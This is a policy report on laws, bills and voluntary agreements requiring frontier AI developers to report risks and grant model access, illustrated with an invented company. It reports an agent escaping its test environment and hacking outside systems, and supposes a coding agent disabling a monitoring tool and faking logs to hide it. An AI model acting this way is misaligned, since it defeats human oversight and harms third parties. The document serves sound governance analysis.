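# Mandatory reporting and model access for frontier AI developers

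## What reporting and access duties are

Reporting and access duties are legal obligations on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Under a reporting duty, a company must tell a government or the public that a model exists, what dangers the company has found in it, or what has gone wrong with it. Under an access duty, the company must let an outside body examine the model itself. Most US laws identify frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train their models, with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

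Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the developers, who until recently chose what to disclose. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and New York will from January 2027, but the US federal government does not. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus in Congress on what a binding law should contain.

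### How a company makes a frontier model, and who knows what

A model takes months to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages. First, the developer collects and filters text, images and other data. In pre-training, the main training run, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its errors. In post-training, staff refine the resulting "base model" with specialised examples and by rewarding good outputs, testing it between rounds until it meets their specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface or a filter that blocks harmful requests, and deploy it. The company may use the model internally well before any customer has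 access. The stages overlap, and developers keep updating a model after its release.

Tarn is an invented company based in California. It sells in New York and the EU, and is big enough that every law and bill mentioned below covers it. In January 2027 its managers plan a training run, which lasts from March to June.

In January the managers know the budget, the number of chips and the data they intend to use, while outsiders have to infer what they can from chip orders and job advertisements. Developers usually say little about their training data. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges legitimate reasons for this, such as intellectual property and security, although silence can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. The data matter for safety too, since researchers have shown that filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

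When the training run ends in June, even Tarn does not know everything the model can do, because developers cannot reliably predict which behaviours will emerge from training. Over the summer, its staff learn some of this by testing whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone work with a pathogen or deceive the people who supervise it. They see the tests that went badly and the versions Tarn discarded, and they hear the arguments about whether a worrying result counts. Outsiders get the account in Tarn's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

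In July, while the tests are still going on, Tarn's engineers start using the model in their own work. This is internal deployment, the stage when the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know is widest. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market through users, researchers, journalists and competitors. They have no such sources for a model that only employees use, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, says it is unclear whether such models go through the same assessment as released ones.

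Researchers disagree about what the term should cover. Kwon and Casper use it for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that are on sale, if the company uses them for privileged tasks such as AI research or producing training data for a successor. The wider definition seems more useful for a regulator, because releasing a model to customers doesn't remove its access to Tarn's training code.

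Tarn releases the model in mid-October. Anyone with an account can then probe it, but only as a finished product with its filters in place. Tarn keeps the test records and the logs of what the model did in July.

In one case from July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was evaluating it and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was the source. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, so for five days the public knew of the break-in but had no official word on whose model was behind it.

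### What a government can require

The simplest requirement is that a developer make itself known, either by registering as a company or by notifying an authority of a particular training run that is planned or under way. For Tarn, notice of a training run would fall between January and March, before there is any model to examine. California's SB 53 covers a developer once it has begun to train a model above the threshold, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). But Kwon and Casper note that the law has no registration mechanism, so the state has to work out for itself which companies the law covers. New York's RAISE Act does have a register, which identifies developers but not their internal systems. The FRONTIER Act, a leading federal bill, would have large developers register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary*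 (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. As described, these registers would not show an official that Tarn's run had started.

Other reporting duties cover documents about risk. A safety framework sets out in general how a developer assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. A risk assessment is the developer's written judgement of the harms a model could cause and how well its safeguards reduce them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and finds some version of both documents in all of them. Under SB 53, Tarn must publish its framework and can be fined up to a million dollars per violation if it breaks its own rules. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless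 it sets another reasonable schedule. (Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.) So the state could receive a first summary on the July deployment around the time of the October release, or perhaps before it, but the summary would not include the underlying test data. The FRONTIER Act would also require a public transparency report on each new frontier model, due no later than its deployment.

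Developers file incident reports in response to particular events rather than on a schedule. Suppose that in August a coding agent built on Tarn's new model switches off a monitoring tool and writes false log entries to conceal it, but nobody is hurt. California counts a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls as a "critical safety incident", unless it happened in a test designed to provoke deception, and Tarn would have 15 days to report it. The limit is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines according to the harm done, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health or property. Tarn's harmless incident might not qualify under the Code unless it amounted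 to a serious cybersecurity breach. A federal bill of June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous capabilities as well as accidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, so a bad enough test result in June could start the reporting period.

All of these rely on the company's description of its own model, whereas access lets outsiders produce their own evidence. How much they can produce depends on whether they get only an ordinary account or also a version without safeguards, the model's intermediate reasoning and the developer's earlier test results. The EU Code says that access may include the last three where security permits, and recommends at least twenty business days of it before release, which for Tarn means from mid-September. The Code also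 asks developers to engage independent external evaluators, except for models that are similarly safe to earlier ones or safer. In the United States, according to CSIS, California and New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation, while Illinois kept one.

An outside evaluator can be a private or public body. Under the American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Tarn might then have to provide its model in mid-August to keep its October date. Federal access is currently voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days, and the Commerce Department's centre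 for testing AI models (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) has evaluation agreements with five companies.

### The basic argument, and the basic worry

The argument for compelling developers to report and grant access is that they hold the evidence about risks that fall partly on other people. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so a developer may have too little incentive to invest in preventing them. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that keeps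 regulators out: oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to provide. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

The comparison with nuclear plants is a little generous to AI. Mature safety-critical industries often have quantified reliability standards that inspectors can check against. Nobody can yet give comparable assurances about an AI system, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Under a reporting duty, a company can only pass on what it has found out, which may not be enough.

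This is a large part of the case for adding access to reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, called the approach "trust but verify", meaning that policy should rely on developers' expertise but let others validate their claims. There is some evidence that outsiders find problems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic was under no legal duty of the kind described here, so supporters of such duties can cite the example to show that access is useful, and opponents can cite it to show that developers may grant access without being required to.

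But these duties raise worries about cost, secrecy and rules that become outdated. Cost is probably the smallest worry for companies of Tarn's size. Charnock and colleagues concede that the tests they would like repeated every 90 days need a lot of computing infrastructure and careful work, but developers already report such results when they release a model.

The need for secrecy is a harder problem. The share of its computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and a sudden rise might push competitors to speed up. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sharing the sensitive parts only with regulators and trusted third parties. That answers much of the objection to publication, though the regulator would still have to protect the sensitive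 information. It also doesn't prevent a regulator from objecting to what it reads, which reporting is meant to allow.

The worry that reporting requirements will become outdated seems the most serious, because it applies to confidential filings as well as public ones. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. A threshold based on training computation misses the gains that developers now get by letting a model compute for longer during use. Named tests also date quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest two benchmarks for regular reporting but add in a footnote that the strongest models may already be close to the maximum score on them. Waiting for a better-informed rule is also risky, since the harm may come first. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma" and doesn't claim to resolve it.

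### The law on 4 December 2026

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted in 2026 |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force since January 2026 |
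| FRONTIER Act, American AI Security Act, AI Incident Reporting Act | United States (federal) | Bills in Congress; none enacted |
| Model testing by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | United Kingdom | Voluntary, by agreement with developers |

Federal duties are the least settled. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only the less stringent state laws, and her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

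People disagree about how much compulsion all this justifies. Supporters of voluntary commitments would let developers decide what to disclose and whom to give access. Others want the law to require publication and reporting but leave decisions about a model to the company. Still others want a regulator that can demand information and access on its own initiative. Under the most demanding position, a government could stop a model by withholding approval before release or by ordering a halt once the danger is clear.

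## The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments think a government can learn more from developers, and learn it sooner, by agreement than by statute. The Trump administration and some free-market writers hold this view most firmly, and the companies hold it less firmly than one might expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his company has long advocated "well-considered regulation", although he has also signed the main voluntary agreement now in effect.

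### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also agreed to work towards sharing what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to publish a report on every significant new model they released, though not on models they kept internal. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

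The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below that point. The company could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but it should still share them with trusted bodies, including its home government.

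Three months later the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. In 2026 the Trump administration renegotiated the two agreements and extended the programme to five companies.

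The executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", followed Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the order includes a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, and new instructions on protecting federal systems. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the review as a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations, which is narrower than a general safety test. Agencies completed the framework by early August, and Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), though OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions".

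### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

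The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Suppose that Tarn, the invented company from the previous section, had signed:

1. Tarn's own controls would monitor the model during training and deployment, both for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and for attempts to get into other systems.
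2. An internal team would check that the controls worked. When Tarn's coding agent switched off a monitoring tool in August, this team should have found the gap and made sure that engineers closed it.
3. An external auditor or evaluator would assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection were working as intended.
4. An independent committee of Tarn's board would receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixed the problems they found.

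None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. The auditor also examines Tarn's controls, so a clean audit would show that the monitoring worked as designed, but not that Tarn designed it well. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies promise only to meet regularly and agree on standards.

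The deadlines were set later, when the companies met on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement on the results. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The order is slightly odd, because the auditors are to be hired a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against.

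### Why an agreement might work better than a law

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary arrangements to demonstrate. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, and by early June the president had signed an order on testing models before release. The Accord's signatories are supposed to have auditors three months after signing. Illinois also enacted its frontier law in 2026, but the law's annual independent audits don't begin until 2028, according to Tam.

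In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño gives as much weight to the ability to change voluntary commitments later as to their early start. He argues that rules that apply before any harm has occurred tend to become too prescriptive and can hold back innovation. Under the Accord, a company can revise its controls as its models change and choose an auditor without waiting for a government office to license one. He also thinks the audits would help courts after an accident by making it easier to tell a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time.

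But a government can also drop a voluntary policy quickly. Biden's executive order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. He would have needed Congress to remove a statutory duty. According to PPC Land, 17 months passed before a federal review of new models returned, this time as a voluntary one.

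In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes imposing standards for now because he doubts that policymakers have the expertise to design them. He acknowledges that the United States relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" as they begin to automate their own research. He also lists standards that don't exist, from cybersecurity rules for data centres to testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems.

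Ball's doubt has some support, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that nobody yet has a standard process for testing them (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made along the way. If Congress had written those methods into law, companies might now be passing tests that no longer measured the danger. Ball's argument is strongest against rules that tell a company how safe its model must be or how to prove it. It is much weaker against a duty to hand over test results that a company already has, since officials can demand those before they know where to set a standard.

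The administration prefers to describe its relationship with the companies as a partnership. The June order calls for agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). At the signing of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The underlying argument is that companies will be more candid about problems if they expect help rather than a fine. A company that expects a fine for what it reveals will have lawyers go over each sentence, and its staff may avoid writing down a worrying result or looking for one.

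Aviation offers some evidence that voluntary reporting can work. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. However, airlines and pilots also have a legal duty to report accidents. The example therefore supports protecting people who report voluntarily, but gives little support for having no mandatory reporting. In AI, the 2024 agreements gave government testers model access that they had no power to demand, although this doesn't show how candid the companies were about everything else.

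The US government has not always acted as a partner either. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, which argues for much stronger government action. The restrictions came in the same month as the order on voluntary reviews. A developer would have good reason to consider them when deciding how much to show government testers. Londoño's main complaint about the Accord is related, since it is that the Accord doesn't set out when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with what tools. The partnership argument may therefore require some law, if only to limit what officials can do with the information they receive.

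Trump mostly cites competition with other countries. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that he warned against restrictions that would "stifle" AI on the day of the Accord. His administration describes AI development as an economic and strategic contest, above all with China. In his opening statement to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, he called American technological dominance "a national security imperative".

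The longer a rule would delay a model, the more this argument counts against it. Ball estimates that new models were arriving every three to four months by early 2026. A compulsory 30-day hold before each release could take up a quarter to a third of that interval, unless it overlapped with the company's own testing. Tarn's quarterly summary to California would take some staff time but would not delay a release. The competition argument is therefore a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a weak objection to reporting. Amodei also disputes the assumption that delay is only a disadvantage. For years his company tried to create a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. This is perhaps the most optimistic case for letting developers set their own standards. By September 2026 he had concluded that the industry also needed to slow the improvement of its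 models so that safety work could keep up.

A voluntary agreement can also include companies and governments that no single legislature controls. The Seoul signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as firms from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed a declaration in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists promises to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls for joint action because frontier models cross borders and no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Signing was voluntary, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

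### Who can enforce the promises

| Promise | What can happen if a company breaks it |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No body has the job of enforcing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act if a public promise misled consumers. |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No international body can act. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, because SB 53 turned that part of the promise into law. |
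| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | The centre can ask for a model but has no statutory power to demand one. |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The president can direct his agencies. A developer that declines a review breaks no law. |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House can apply political pressure, and the FTC could act against deception. |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | The signatories have not made clear how they would enforce it. |

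The FTC is the most plausible enforcer in the United States, because federal law lets it pursue companies for deceptive practices. Londoño relies on this when he argues that a public promise still gives the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors". If a company announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order, and penalties follow if the company violates it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he would be deciding whether to pursue companies he is supposed to work with.

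The Accord's wording makes the case for voluntary commitments harder to make. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. The Accord instead says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, and the former official notes that nobody could prove such a statement false. The Accord ends more firmly, with a declaration that the companies "are committed to doing this".

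The December deadlines are an improvement because an outsider could check whether a company had hired an auditor by the end of the month, though it would be harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see. The deadlines also come from a White House statement about what the companies agreed to, and the FTC would probably have a stronger case if each company had itself made the promise to the public.

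The signatories have promised to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Congress could protect joint safety work by statute, so even companies that like the voluntary approach have a reason to want some legislation.

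## The case for publication and reporting by law

Supporters of publication and reporting laws agree with much of the case for voluntary measures, including its doubts about whether legislators could write good safety standards today. They would let each developer choose its own safety rules, but the law would require it to publish them, follow them, and tell the authorities about certain risks and accidents. A developer that broke its own rules would face consequences. California adopted this approach in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

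### Trust but verify

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. He did so because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which followed the veto, backed no particular bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted the report's "trust but verify" approach, and the legislature cited the report in the bill's opening findings.

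Those findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the law, include a reason to require reporting by law. The major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A voluntary norm has the least effect on the companies least willing to follow it. A legal duty also helps the more open companies, because a developer that publishes an embarrassing result knows that its large competitors must summarise theirs too.

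A longer-term argument for disclosure is that it gives lawmakers evidence for future laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to ease the "evidence dilemma" between regulating too early and too late. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify their claims, and later laws can draw on the results. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as a way to create the "information infrastructure" that future policy will need.

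Suppose a legislature wanted every developer to test whether its models could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2025 it would have had to guess which test to require and what score should count as alarming. After several years of published frameworks and release reports, legislators could see which tests Tarn and its competitors had chosen, what score each had treated as dangerous, and whether a test had missed a problem that turned up later. They could then write the most useful test into law. This works only if companies publish enough detail for a comparison and the legislature returns to the subject.

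People who doubt that officials can write good standards can still support mandatory publication and reporting. Dean Ball, who opposes imposing standards for now, sat on the Carnegie report's advisory group. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. Few people understand both the models and the law, and the state and the companies are both hiring from that group.

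### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies in full to "large" frontier developers such as Tarn, the invented Californian company. A large developer has a model above the compute threshold and annual revenue above $500 million.

Tarn's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include:

- how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and which safeguards it then applies
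- how it reviews those decisions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it protects the model's weights from theft
- how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight.

Tarn must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The statute only requires the company to describe its approach. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors, and Tarn could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses any. But once Tarn publishes a rule, it has to follow it. Suppose the framework says that staff won't use a new model widely until the safety team has tested whether it can disable monitoring, and in July Tarn's engineers start using the model widely before the team has finished. The state could seek a penalty even if no harm had resulted.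 If the framework had said only that Tarn "takes test results into account", the state would have a much weaker case.

By the October release, Tarn must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer's report has to include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this is enough, so the duty adds little work for a company that already publishes thorough ones. The duty applies to new and substantially modified models, but not to a model that Tarn never makes available to outsiders.

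Tarn instead reports risk from internal use in the regular summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute sets no required level of detail for these summaries. It also gives the Office no power to demand the full assessment or to test the model, so the state has little means of verifying what Tarn reports about this risk.

Tarn must report critical safety incidents to the same Office. The August episode, in which its coding agent disabled the monitoring tool, would count only if the way the agent did so also demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Tarn would be the first to judge whether it did.

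SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Tarn may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions in advance, but an investigator could later compare the two versions.

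The public can read only some of what the law makes companies write:

| Document | Who can read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone | The text, minus redactions |
| Transparency report | Anyone | The text, minus redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Staff at the Office of Emergency Services who need to know | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
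| Critical safety incident reports | The Office, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government | An anonymised annual overview, starting in January 2027 |
| Whistleblower reports | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | An anonymised annual overview of those the Attorney General has reviewed, starting in January 2027 |

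Whistleblowers may be the best check on whether a company's filings are true, since they can see the test records. SB 53's special protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Tarn must also give them an anonymous internal channel, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

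If Tarn dismissed an employee who had made such a report, she would first have to show that the report contributed to the decision. Tarn would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer on another team would also have some protection. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53.

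SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

### What New York and Illinois add

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' laws.

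The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

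From 1 January 2027, large developers will have somewhat heavier duties in New York than in California. They must write more detailed frameworks, report incidents sooner, and register with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports. California gave the equivalent work to an emergency agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes, so New York's filings may get more attention from people whose main job is to read them.

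Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An audit could catch a violation that no employee reports. For example, an auditor could check whether Tarn had followed its framework by comparing when engineers started using the model with when the safety team finished its tests. But an auditor who looks only at compliance would have no reason to object to a framework that promised very little.

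According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener predicted that the audit provisions California dropped could return under the next governor, who takes office in January 2027.

Two other California bills deal with who would do this checking. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. These bodies were an early version of what people now call independent verification organizations. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm its model caused. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct.

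Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, a familiar problem that both bills respond to. A register would make it easier to identify a careless auditor. SB 813 carries more risk, since a lenient certifier could give a company legal protection as well as a good reputation.

### The first year of SB 53

Some companies prepared for SB 53 before it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic, for example, published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but they can't tell how many incident reports or internal-use summaries the Office of Emergency Services has received. The Office's first annual report on incidents will come out in 2027 at the earliest, at least fifteen months after Newsom signed the law. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the law doesn't require it to cover internal-use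 summaries.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the group couldn't ask a court to settle its claim.

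The July attack on Hugging Face was a much bigger test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The main request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, was to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security. SB 53 would then require a particular safety practice instead of leaving the choice to each company.

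On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

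OpenAI says California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also points to the technical and independent reports published since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and the cover of the complaint doesn't list SB 53. The statute may still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53, notably that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

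The older laws are more useful to a prosecutor who wants to change a company's conduct. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking its publication and reporting duties. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation per defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

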